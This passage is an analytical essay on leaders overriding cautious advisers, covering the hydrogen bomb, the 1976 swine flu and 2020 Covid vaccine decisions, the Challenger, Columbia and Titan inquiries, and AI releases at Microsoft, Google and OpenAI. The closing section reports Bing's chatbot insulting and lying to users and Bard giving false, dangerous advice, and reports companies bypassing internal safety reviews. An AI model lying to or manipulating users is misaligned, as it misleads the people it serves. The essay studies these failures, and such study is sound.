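Supporters of the bomb campaigned effectively over the following weeks. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950), had set its staff to study the weapon that autumn, and he lobbied President Truman to build it. Senator Edwin Johnson, another member of that committee, revealed the secret on television in November, after which Truman could no longer refuse in private. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could not let the Soviet Union be the only country with such a bomb. In early December, Oppenheimer's committee reconsidered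 its advice, and no member wished to change it.

Truman had asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defence Louis Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him. On 31 January 1950 they recommended finding out whether the bomb would work. Lilienthal had signed the recommendation but tried to explain his doubts. According to people who were there, Truman asked whether the Russians could build it, was told they could, and said that in that case he had no choice. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. The same day he announced that the commission would continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

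The scientists' agreement carried less weight than one might expect because much of their case was not about science. Physicists were the experts on whether deuterium would ignite, but generals, senators and diplomats could claim at least as much right to advise on whether the country should give up a weapon that its rival might get, and they had better access to Truman.

The committee estimated that an American effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. This also helped its opponents, because it suggested that a Soviet effort might succeed too. Edward Teller, the physicist who pushed hardest for the bomb, had written to Fermi in 1945 that if it could be built, Americans could delay it but not prevent it. The committee's majority asked Truman to give up the bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. Fermi and Rabi's pledge would have let him test Soviet intentions first,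 but the United States never offered it.

People still disagree about whether the advice was right. The committee's technical doubts were reasonable. As late as August 1950, Los Alamos, the laboratory doing the work, wrote that it was "still impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible or worth the money (Los Alamos, 1950). A better design appeared in 1951, and the United States tested a full-scale device in 1952, three years before the first comparable Soviet test. York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged that the overruled advice had been basically correct. He had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, so he had no obvious reason to favour the committee. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, however, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Both may be right, since the United States could have waited safely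 even if Stalin had gone ahead.

### The swine flu vaccine, 1976

In January 1976, influenza spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One man died, about a dozen others fell ill, and as many as 500 may have caught the virus. The virus resembled the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 probably had no protection against it. Yet by March, investigators had found no human outbreak outside the camp.

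Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) wrote *The Swine Flu Affair*, a reconstruction of what happened next, for Joseph Califano, who became the federal health secretary in 1977. On 10 March 1976 David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), chaired a meeting of outside experts. Most seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody mentioned a figure. A repeat of 1918 was less likely still, because the virus would have to spread widely and also be unusually deadly. If these were independent and each had a 2% chance, the chance of both would be 1 in 2,500. At 20% each, it would be 1 in 25.

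Russell Alexander, from the public health school at the University of Washington, asked at what point, given both the preparations and the progress of the disease, officials would stop preparing to immunise everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. He thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies, and expected the public to cooperate quickly if the flu appeared in another city. Nobody answered him, and he spoke so mildly that other members barely remembered what he said afterwards.

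Sencer and his staff had discussed stockpiling the vaccine the day before and rejected the idea. If officials waited for an outbreak, they might act too late, because the vaccine takes two weeks to protect people, while flu makes them ill within days and can cross the country by plane. One of Sencer's colleagues also warned him how it would look if people died after officials had made a vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". The medical argument was serious, but Sencer did not let the meeting test it. He chose not to call on Martin Goldfield, a New Jersey official who wanted to separate making the vaccine from giving it.

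Stockpiling would have been useful for the same reason as a limited first stage of a release, because officials could still use stored vaccine later but could not undo a vaccination. Its success depended on how fast they could vaccinate people once the flu spread. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking the army whether it could inoculate the whole country in two to four weeks, which would have addressed the main objection, but nobody followed up.

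On 13 March Sencer finished a nine-page memorandum for his superiors. He called a pandemic "a strong possibility", listed the American deaths of 1918 among his opening facts, and set out four options:

- do nothing
- produce vaccine for everyone, with the government buying only part of it and people getting their injections in the usual ways
- run a programme through federal and state agencies alone
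- run a national programme that also used private doctors

Sencer recommended the last option. Neustadt and Fineberg say the others were written to be rejected, a common device in government. None of the options was to make the vaccine and then wait. Manufacturers, who grow the vaccine in eggs, needed an order within about two weeks. Sencer applied that deadline to the whole plan, calling it "go or no go", although injections could not start before the summer.

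The danger seemed more certain as the news moved up through the government. When David Mathews, the health secretary, asked how probable a pandemic was, an official replied, "Unknown." That same morning, Mathews wrote to the president's budget director that, according to projections, the virus would kill one million Americans in 1976. Budget staff suspected Sencer was exaggerating, but they mostly questioned his costs. One participant in the White House discussions called the memorandum "a gun to our head", because it would probably leak if President Ford refused.

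Ford had the authority to refuse, and he looked for dissent. On 24 March he met experts including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, then for objections, and offered to hear any doubts in private. Nobody spoke up or came to see him. Some of the experts thought he had already decided, and one later regretted keeping quiet. Alexander was not there, because Ford's staff had drawn up the guest list with help from officials who wanted the programme. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress to pay for vaccine for every American.

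Manufacturers' worries about lawsuits delayed the injections until October. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received them, twice as many as in any earlier flu season, but the pandemic had not come. Doctors had reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that can be fatal, among vaccinated people, and officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Later studies put the extra risk at about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. That would have been a small risk to accept in a deadly pandemic, but the vaccine had brought almost no benefit.

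Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it, and written down its assumptions so it could check them later. They found that Ford had no basis for changing course in July, because nobody had told him in March what evidence should make him do so. This is a stronger criticism than saying there was no pandemic, since nobody could have known that in March.

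Sencer never accepted that the programme was a mistake. Thirty years later, he and Millar, both insiders, defended the government in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* for putting protection of the public first. Their argument supports ordering the vaccine better than it supports giving it to 40 million people after months without another outbreak. People also disagree about Sencer's motives. His memorandum reads as if he designed it to make refusal impossible, but colleagues told Neustadt and Fineberg that he had simply made the strongest case he could.

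### The Covid-19 vaccine, 2020

President Trump wanted a Covid-19 vaccine before the election of 3 November 2020. That summer, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had to authorise it, decided to ask manufacturers for a median of two months of safety follow-up after the final dose, meaning that at least half of the people in a trial had to be followed for at least two months. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, later explained that its staff chose the period after reviewing when side effects usually appear. The staff told the companies about it informally while the large final trials were being set up.

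The fullest account comes from a 2022 report by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a panel of the House of Representatives with a Democratic majority. The report's tone is openly hostile to Trump's White House, but its account of the main events is based on messages from the time and on testimony by Hahn, whom Trump had appointed.

In September the FDA sent its formal guidance to the health department and the White House for approval. By then the standard was clearly going to push any authorisation past the election. Hahn testified that Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, and other officials objected to the 60-day requirement. FDA staff had hoped to publish the guidance on 23 September. That day Meadows reportedly told Hahn by phone that the White House would not approve it, and Trump publicly called it "a political move". Local 10 (2022) reported a delay of more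 than three weeks.

Hahn refused to change the guidance. He told the subcommittee that any change would become public and further reduce confidence in vaccines. He is also quoted as saying that he "totally supported the science" (Stars and Stripes, 2022). He had limited power to insist, because the health secretary could reverse the FDA's scientific decisions and the president could dismiss him.

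On 6 October, the FDA's staff published the two-month standard without asking the White House for permission, in an appendix to briefing papers for a meeting of outside vaccine experts. Hahn had told the White House only that the papers were coming out. Later that day, Meadows called to say that the formal guidance now had approval. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Covid Report Stirs Calls for FDA to Rebuild Public Trust* describes the agency as having "muscled" the guidance past the White House. The companies already knew the standard, but publishing it meant that nobody could weaken it without the public noticing.

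The manufacturers had also made it harder to rush a vaccine. In September nine companies jointly pledged to apply for authorization only after a large final trial showed that their vaccines were safe and effective. The White House could pressure Hahn, but it could not easily make a company apply early. The companies had a commercial reason for caution, since people might refuse a vaccine that seemed timed for an election.

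Pfizer applied on 20 November. The FDA's outside experts discussed Pfizer's vaccine on 10 December, and that evening Hahn told Meadows that the agency had decided to authorise it. Early on 11 December, Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn get the vaccines out at once. Newspapers then reported that Meadows had told Hahn to resign if he did not authorise the vaccine by the end of the day.

Hahn publicly denied this the same day, calling it an untrue account and saying that Meadows had encouraged the FDA to keep working quickly. He later testified that the call was "very demonstrative" and that Meadows broke off a remark that Hahn thought might concern his job. When Hahn asked for clarification, Meadows hung up. The denial and the testimony can both be true if Meadows hinted at dismissal without stating it, but the denial left out the hint. The FDA authorised the vaccine that day. It had made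 its decision the evening before, so the call probably affected the timing by hours at most.

One objection to the two-month standard is that the delay led to deaths. More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 by early December, so even a short delay mattered. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked and applied for authorisation 11 days later, once it had enough safety data. The standard therefore delayed the application by about 11 days at most, unless Pfizer would have applied before knowing whether the vaccine worked. Britain authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States, but that gap came from how the two regulators reviewed the evidence, not from the standard.

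Starting 11 days earlier would probably have saved some lives, though far fewer than the daily death toll suggests, because the first supplies were limited and protection takes time to develop. Those lives have to be weighed against the chance of missing a serious side effect and the number of people who would have refused a vaccine they thought politicians had rushed. Nobody has a reliable figure for either. The follow-up standard seems defensible mainly because it was short and because most of the follow-up happened while the company was still testing whether the vaccine worked. A six-month standard would have been much harder to justify.

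Hahn had given way only weeks before the dispute over the guidance. On 23 August, the day before the Republican convention began, the FDA authorised convalescent plasma, a treatment that uses blood from people who have recovered. At a White House press conference, Hahn greatly overstated how many lives it would save, and he apologised the next day. His character alone cannot explain why he stood firm over the vaccine. FDA scientists had set the standard for the vaccine before anyone knew the results, and the companies had publicly promised not to apply too soon.

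### Comparing the four decisions

| | Poison gas | Hydrogen bomb | Swine flu vaccine | Covid-19 vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted action | Churchill | Strauss, McMahon, Teller and the Joint Chiefs | Sencer and other health officials | Trump and Meadows |
| Who could refuse | Churchill; in practice also his military chiefs and allies | Truman | Ford | The FDA, though superiors could reverse its decisions; manufacturers could decline to apply |
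| Alternative | Ordinary bombing, with gas kept for retaliation | More and better atomic bombs; an international pledge | Make the vaccine and wait | Authorise after two months of follow-up |
| What decided it | Little military advantage and likely retaliation | Fear that the Soviet Union would build one | A single deadline and fear of blame | A published standard and companies unwilling to rush |
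| Main dispute | Whether conscience mattered | Whether waiting was safe, and whether Stalin would have responded | Whether waiting would have worked in a pandemic | How many lives the delay cost |

Advisers who urged restraint did best when they could point to a test that the leader had accepted or could not quietly change. Churchill had named his conditions for using gas, and the FDA had told companies, before any results came in, what data to collect. Truman's test was whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb, which favoured the advisers who wanted to go ahead. In 1976 Alexander asked for a test but did not get one.

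These four cases were chosen because they are famous and well documented, so they cannot show how often any of this happens. A different selection could easily make caution look better or worse. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug thalidomide, for example, would add a clear success for delay. British or American governments also made all four decisions, and their leaders worried more about voters, newspapers and allies than about sales.

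The choices differed in how reversible they were. Truman could still have cancelled work on the hydrogen bomb after approving it, whereas an injection or a gas attack cannot be undone. The records also vary in quality. Churchill wrote his minute at the time, while Neustadt and Fineberg relied heavily on interviews with people who already knew that the pandemic had not come and who had reputations to defend.

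## Accident inquiries into Challenger, Columbia and the Titan submersible

Accident investigators also question witnesses who know the outcome, but they can usually check the answers against documents and data from before the accident. Official inquiries into the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and of the submersible Titan in 2023, each found that an insider had raised a concern but could not get the people in charge to act on it.

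### The night before the Challenger launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, were supposed to seal the joint. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the evening before the launch, mostly from testimony.

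On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had leaked past the first ring in two joints. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told his colleagues to prepare a recommendation and said engineers rather than programme managers should make it.

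NASA and Thiokol staff first spoke by phone at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood of NASA thought Thiokol was asking for a delay, and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed study, and decided not to tell Aldrich. So the officials with authority over the launch did not take part in the main discussion, which began three hours later.

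Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing the gap would be like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. The first ring would take longer to seal, and if it took too long, the second might not seal either. NASA staff asked him to quantify the danger. He could not, and said he had been trying to get the necessary data since October. When someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, Boisjoly replied that there had been much more of it on the cold flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended not launching below 53°F.

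George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule. At some point that night he asked whether he should wait until April to launch, though he doubted that anyone in Utah heard him. Hardy also said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company could effectively block the launch by holding its position.

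Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, at first supported his engineers. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson used photographs and a sketch to argue against launching, until they realised their arguments were having no effect. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then agreed to recommend the launch.

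They argued that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. The erosion margin did not address Boisjoly's worry about timing, and he had just explained why the second ring might fail.

After Kilminster read out the new recommendation, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. By then an engineer could object only by contradicting his employer in front of its customer. Boisjoly also believed that managers had the right to decide once they had heard him. McDonald kept arguing at the launch site, where NASA staff told him it was not his concern.

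Lund later said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had reversed. Marshall had always made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody had data from flights that cold, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that even if Thiokol had proved that all the seals would fail, it would have been wrong, because five of them held.

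At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the area where ships were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered that question settled at his level. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, additional layers of approval stop more bad projects, but here they could not help because the people in them never received the warning.

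The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials who decided to launch Challenger would have done so if they had known all the facts. That is plausible, but officials asked after seven deaths could hardly have said otherwise. The commission also found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Marshall's pressure reached Lund through his own superior at Thiokol.

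### Accepted risk or a gamble

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation, which she called normalisation of deviance. Engineers find something the design does not allow for, study it, and decide that it is safe enough for the next flight. When that flight succeeds, they come to expect the flaw and judge a slightly worse case against the new standard. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking a life. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses Vaughan's book alongside other views.

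Much of the testimony to the commission fits this account. In July 1985, after a primary O-ring had failed to seal, NASA made the problem a formal launch constraint. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. His project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion was never entered in the system that would have alerted Aldrich. Even Boisjoly's main chart, copied unchanged from an earlier presentation, gave the reasons for continuing to fly.

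Later users of Vaughan's term sometimes change its meaning. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Self evaluation tool* describes people who consciously violate limits and get away with it. In Vaughan's version, people think they are following the rules, which is more troubling for an organisation because they see nothing to report.

Boisjoly, in *Ethical Decisions*, called the private discussion at Thiokol an unethical forum that produced a management decision to launch. In his view, the managers had heard a specific warning and chose to take the risk. The House Committee on Science and Technology's own inquiry put more weight on years of poor technical decisions about the joint. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that NASA officials told the commission they had rejected the engineers' advice because the data "didn't hold together".

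Vaughan's explanation fits NASA's managers better than Thiokol's. Mulloy had approved flight after flight with the same problem, and he seems to have believed in his safety margin. Thiokol's managers accepted their engineers' advice at about ten o'clock and dropped it by eleven, without any new evidence about cold O-rings. Years of habit cannot explain so quick a change, but a wish to satisfy the customer can. Even so, the managers may not have knowingly gambled, since Lund could have honestly concluded that he had failed to prove the danger.

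The dispute affects the remedy. NASA could solve the problem by replacing managers if a few of them had gambled, but if the organisation had come to regard damage as normal, their replacements would make the same decisions.

### Columbia and the missing photographs

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, seventeen years after Challenger and under different managers, and its seven crew members died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Most earlier flights had also lost foam without disaster, and managers had come to see it as a repair job rather than a threat to the crew.

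The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) described intense pressure to keep to the schedule. NASA had committed to finishing the American core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to that date. In October 2002, foam hit a booster on another flight, and managers let the next shuttles fly before they had dealt with the cause.

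While Columbia was in orbit, engineers studying the foam strike wanted the military to photograph the wing. The board identified three requests, made through different channels. One manager had already approached the Defense Department when Linda Ham, who chaired the team running the mission, asked whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images. She did not learn that the engineers analysing the damage wanted them, and she stopped the effort to obtain them. One of these engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email objecting to the decision but never sent it.

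With Columbia, as with Challenger, engineers had to show that the situation was dangerous, instead of managers having to show that it was safe. The engineers needed pictures to establish that the damage was serious, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures.

Photographs might not have saved the crew. At the board's request, NASA studied whether it could have launched another shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue them. It concluded that a rescue might have been possible if managers had recognised the damage within the first few days and everything had gone well.

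NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that this "did not reflect reality". The board also concluded that the institutional causes of the Challenger accident "have not been fixed" and, as quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, that the agency's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". These findings are not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, because the board gave organisational causes equal importance partly at her urging, according to a history published by NASA (2006).

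### Taking exceptions away from the programme

The board's main organisational proposal was an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would have complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers of them, and would decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's costs or schedule. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint on his own project or left O-ring erosion out of the records his superiors saw.

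Under this idea, programme managers would still choose when to fly, but to get an exception to a technical rule, they would have to ask someone whose budget and career did not depend on the launch date. This differs from giving a safety adviser more influence at the launch meeting. A NASA review to apply the board's lessons more widely found that the agency's safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence, so the problem went beyond the shuttle programme.

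There is little evidence on how well the remedy worked. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations that the board wanted carried out before the next flight. But NASA only had to produce a detailed plan for the technical authority by then, so this result is a poor measure of how the authority performed. When Discovery flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off its tank, and NASA stopped flights again.

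The following summer, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to approve the next launch because of the remaining foam. Their objections reached Michael Griffin, the head of the agency, who overruled them. He reasoned that foam damage would endanger the shuttle more than the crew, who could shelter in the space station. The two officials did not appeal, and the shuttle flew in July 2006 and returned safely. The officials' independence had not given them a veto. But unlike Aldrich in 1986, Griffin knew exactly what the objections were when he decided to launch, and he took public responsibility for overruling them.

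### Titan and its chief executive

Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, was piloting the submersible Titan when it imploded on the way to the wreck of the Titanic on 18 June 2023, killing him and four others. Its hull was carbon fibre, an unusual material for such depths, and no independent body had certified the vessel. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) lists among the direct causes a "toxic workplace environment", in which fear of being fired discouraged staff from raising safety concerns.

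In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations, an experienced submersible pilot, inspected the first of Titan's two hulls and listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He also wanted more tests of the hull before anyone dived in it. Rush met him and other senior staff the next day and said he had hired the director for his careful approach to safety, but that the director's idea of the right approach was now "fundamentally opposite" to his own. OceanGate fired the director four days later. The document library U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible* includes a transcript of the meeting, which Rush had recorded, so the account does not depend on the director's memory.

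Inside the company, the director could not appeal to anyone above Rush. Rush was chief executive, chief pilot, a main investor and secretary of the board, whose meetings consisted mostly of him presenting his plans. The safety manual called for a director of safety, but investigators could not identify anyone in the post, and several employees assumed it was Rush. On paper, a mission director could cancel a dive. When equipment failed near the Titanic in July 2021, the mission director repeatedly ordered the release of a tray of weights so that Titan could surface. Rush refused because he had no spare tray, and proposed that Titan wait on the seabed for up to 24 hours. He gave way only after those on board dropped weights without losing the tray.

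In February 2018 the dismissed director complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles retaliation against seamen who report safety problems. OceanGate sued him in June, accusing him of giving the agency confidential information. The OSHA investigator saw the lawsuit as a warning sign of intimidation, but had a backlog of cases and never began the investigation. The investigator had emailed the Coast Guard, which might have examined the submersible. The Coast Guard later found that the email had not arrived, though it was investigating its own part in the failure. In December the director withdrew his complaint, worn down by the legal fight.

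The U.S. Coast Guard suggests that early intervention might have led OceanGate to follow the rules or give up its Titanic trips. This is uncertain because the director's complaint concerned the first hull, which never went to the Titanic. But he had objected to the company's whole approach to testing, which it kept after replacing that hull.

In spring 2019 OceanGate's director of engineering temporarily stopped Rush by refusing to approve that summer's expedition. The hull was flexing too much, and its sensors indicated possible damage. Rush scheduled more test dives instead. During preparations for one in May, a pilot found a crack in the hull, which OceanGate eventually scrapped. Rush fired the director of engineering soon afterwards. The director said Rush told him that two board members wanted someone to take responsibility for the hull, and that it would not be Rush. A manager who had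 watched both dismissals would have learned that he could be fired for raising an objection, even a correct one.

OceanGate tested Titan's replacement hull no deeper than 170 metres before taking passengers to the Titanic, at about 3,800 metres. In July 2022 people on board heard a loud bang as Titan neared the surface. When a contractor raised this and other concerns, an OceanGate director told her she lacked an "explorer mindset", and the company sent her home early. By the 2023 season OceanGate no longer had a director of engineering.

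The Transportation Safety Board of Canada reached a similar conclusion in milder language in its *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. It found that OceanGate's structure, power dynamics, and social and psychological factors had hindered its management of risk, and that the company did not know how many dives the hull could survive.

### The objections that nobody investigates

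Judging by results at the end of 2018, the OceanGate marine director's warning looked mistaken. On 12 December Rush took the first hull to 3,939 metres alone and returned safely, and OceanGate announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering. The director withdrew his complaint the next day. Titan carried people to the Titanic in 2021 and 2022. If the company had run out of money before the following season, there would have been no inquiry, and his warning might still look excessive.

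Besides objections that leaders overruled without harm, as Griffin did in 2006, inquiries miss the launches that leaders cancelled after a warning. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 launches with these results:

| Before the launch | Launches | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff objected and leaders overruled them | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Nobody objected | 900 | 9 | 1% |

Inquiries into the 14 failures would find an ignored warning in five of them. They would not show that 95 of the 100 overruled objections came before a safe launch, or that a launch was five times as likely to fail when someone had objected. Both facts matter to a leader, because an objection can be a useful warning even if most launches that follow one succeed. Whether it justifies a delay depends on how much harm a failure and a delay would each do. If staff objected before every launch, inquiries would find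 an ignored warning behind every failure, even though the objections would not help predict which launches would fail.

To correct for this, researchers would need a record of every go/no-go decision, with any objections written down before the outcome was known. People unaware of the outcome could grade how specific and serious each objection was. Researchers could then compare failure rates after strong objections, weak ones and none. Because disasters are rare, researchers would also have to count near misses, such as a damaged seal on a flight that landed safely.

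Even this comparison could make warnings seem less useful than they are, because the cases in which leaders went ahead are probably those in which the objections looked weakest. When leaders wait, people usually can't see what would have happened otherwise, although an inspection sometimes shows it, as the one that found a crack in Titan's first hull did.

The O-ring case shows how much uneventful flights can add to an analysis. On the teleconference, NASA and Thiokol compared only flights on which gas had got past a ring, and found trouble in both warm and cold weather. The commission later included the flights without damage, using figures that NASA and Thiokol already had on 27 January. Three of the 20 flights with O-rings at 66°F or warmer had heat damage to the rings, compared with all four flights at 63°F or colder.

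## AI releases that leaders pressed for over internal doubts

No official inquiry has examined an AI release as thoroughly as the Rogers Commission examined the Challenger launch. The public record consists of leaked recordings, accounts by unnamed staff, the companies' own explanations and, more recently, testimony and documents from lawsuits. These sources often show that someone objected but not who overruled them, so the chief executive's role can be unclear even in well-known releases.

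### Microsoft's new Bing

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI began to set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft says reviews powerful models before they are first released or used in a product. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2024 that some colleagues believed the chatbot contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after hearing that Bing was behaving strangely.

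Microsoft denied this at first, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted. After the Times published the story, a Microsoft spokesman said the company had looked again and found small tests that used an early version of GPT-4, which the board had not reviewed beforehand. Kokotajlo's knowledge was second-hand, but the correction confirms his main point. Microsoft's claim that GPT-4 went through the joint review may also be true, because the board could have reviewed the model between the Indian test and the public launch.

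In India, Microsoft had not asked the board, so nobody had to overrule it. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that, before the public launch in February 2023, OpenAI advised Microsoft against releasing a chatbot based on the unfinished GPT-4 so early. OpenAI warned that reducing the chatbot's strange and inaccurate answers might take time. Microsoft had some reason to discount this advice, because its partner's ChatGPT would compete with Bing.

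The warning proved right within days. Bing insulted users, lied to them and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Business Today (2023) reported that Microsoft then spent months getting the chatbot to hold long conversations without outbursts.

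Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that nobody could have discovered such faults in a laboratory. He had a point, since few testers talk to a search engine for two hours, as Roose did. But Microsoft had already tested the chatbot with the public in India, where Fortune (2023) reported that users seem to have met the same behaviour months earlier. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft did not at first disclose that test or its findings. Nobody has shown whether the users' complaints reached Scott.

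The best evidence of pressure from above at Microsoft is a recording obtained by Platformer and quoted in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. In October 2022 the company cut its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply its AI principles to products, to about seven people, down from about 30 at its peak. In the recording, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that there was "very very high" pressure from Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers at great speed. When an employee asked him to reconsider, Montgomery said the pressures remained the same. He promised that the team would not disappear, but Microsoft eliminated it the following March.

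The recording shows what Montgomery told his staff, but not what Nadella told him. Montgomery also had to justify an unpopular decision, and blaming his superiors was convenient. Microsoft replied that it had increased its responsible AI staff across its product teams and central office. That could be true, but staff in product teams report to managers who have products to launch.

The same team had written a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text. The team found that a prompt giving only an artist's name and a medium produced images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work, and suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting this proposal. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the memo. Both statements could be true if Microsoft made smaller changes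 than the team wanted.

### Google's Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, during what the company had reportedly called a "code red" over ChatGPT. Bloomberg's April 2023 account draws on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, and Gustafson quotes from it in *Google Bard AI Chatbot Raises Ethical Concerns From Employees*. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar", another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third thought its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot* reports that about 7,000 people saw an internal message asking Google not to launch Bard.

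Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, reportedly overruled her own team's risk evaluation, which had found that Bard was not ready. According to 9to5Google, she replied that the decision was not hers alone. She told Bloomberg that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. The New York Times reported the same month that she had removed the reviewers' recommendation against launching. She responded that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead.

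If both accounts are right, the leaders received a longer list of dangers but not the reviewers' conclusion. That left them to decide how much each danger mattered, and senior managers who feared losing the search business were likely to judge the dangers tolerable. Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said the company continued to invest in the teams that apply its AI principles, according to HotHardware's *Google's Bard AI Slammed As A Pathological Liar And Worse Than Useless*. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary outside sensitive areas such as biometrics, according to Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat*.

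Bard kept making mistakes after its release, but no plane crash or diving death has been publicly linked to it. The employees were right about the quality of its answers but seem to have overestimated how many people would rely on them when a mistake could be fatal.

### OpenAI's launch dates and user ratings

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board was concerned because the company had released it without telling them. Zilis has children with Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, but Helen Toner, another former director, had said much the same in 2024.

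The most serious evidence about Sam Altman personally came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in a deposition played at the same trial in May 2026. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. She is a better witness than most in these cases because she was under oath and describing a conversation she took part in, though she now runs a competing company.

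Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer assumed the lawyer's account was true, so his testimony is not evidence for it.

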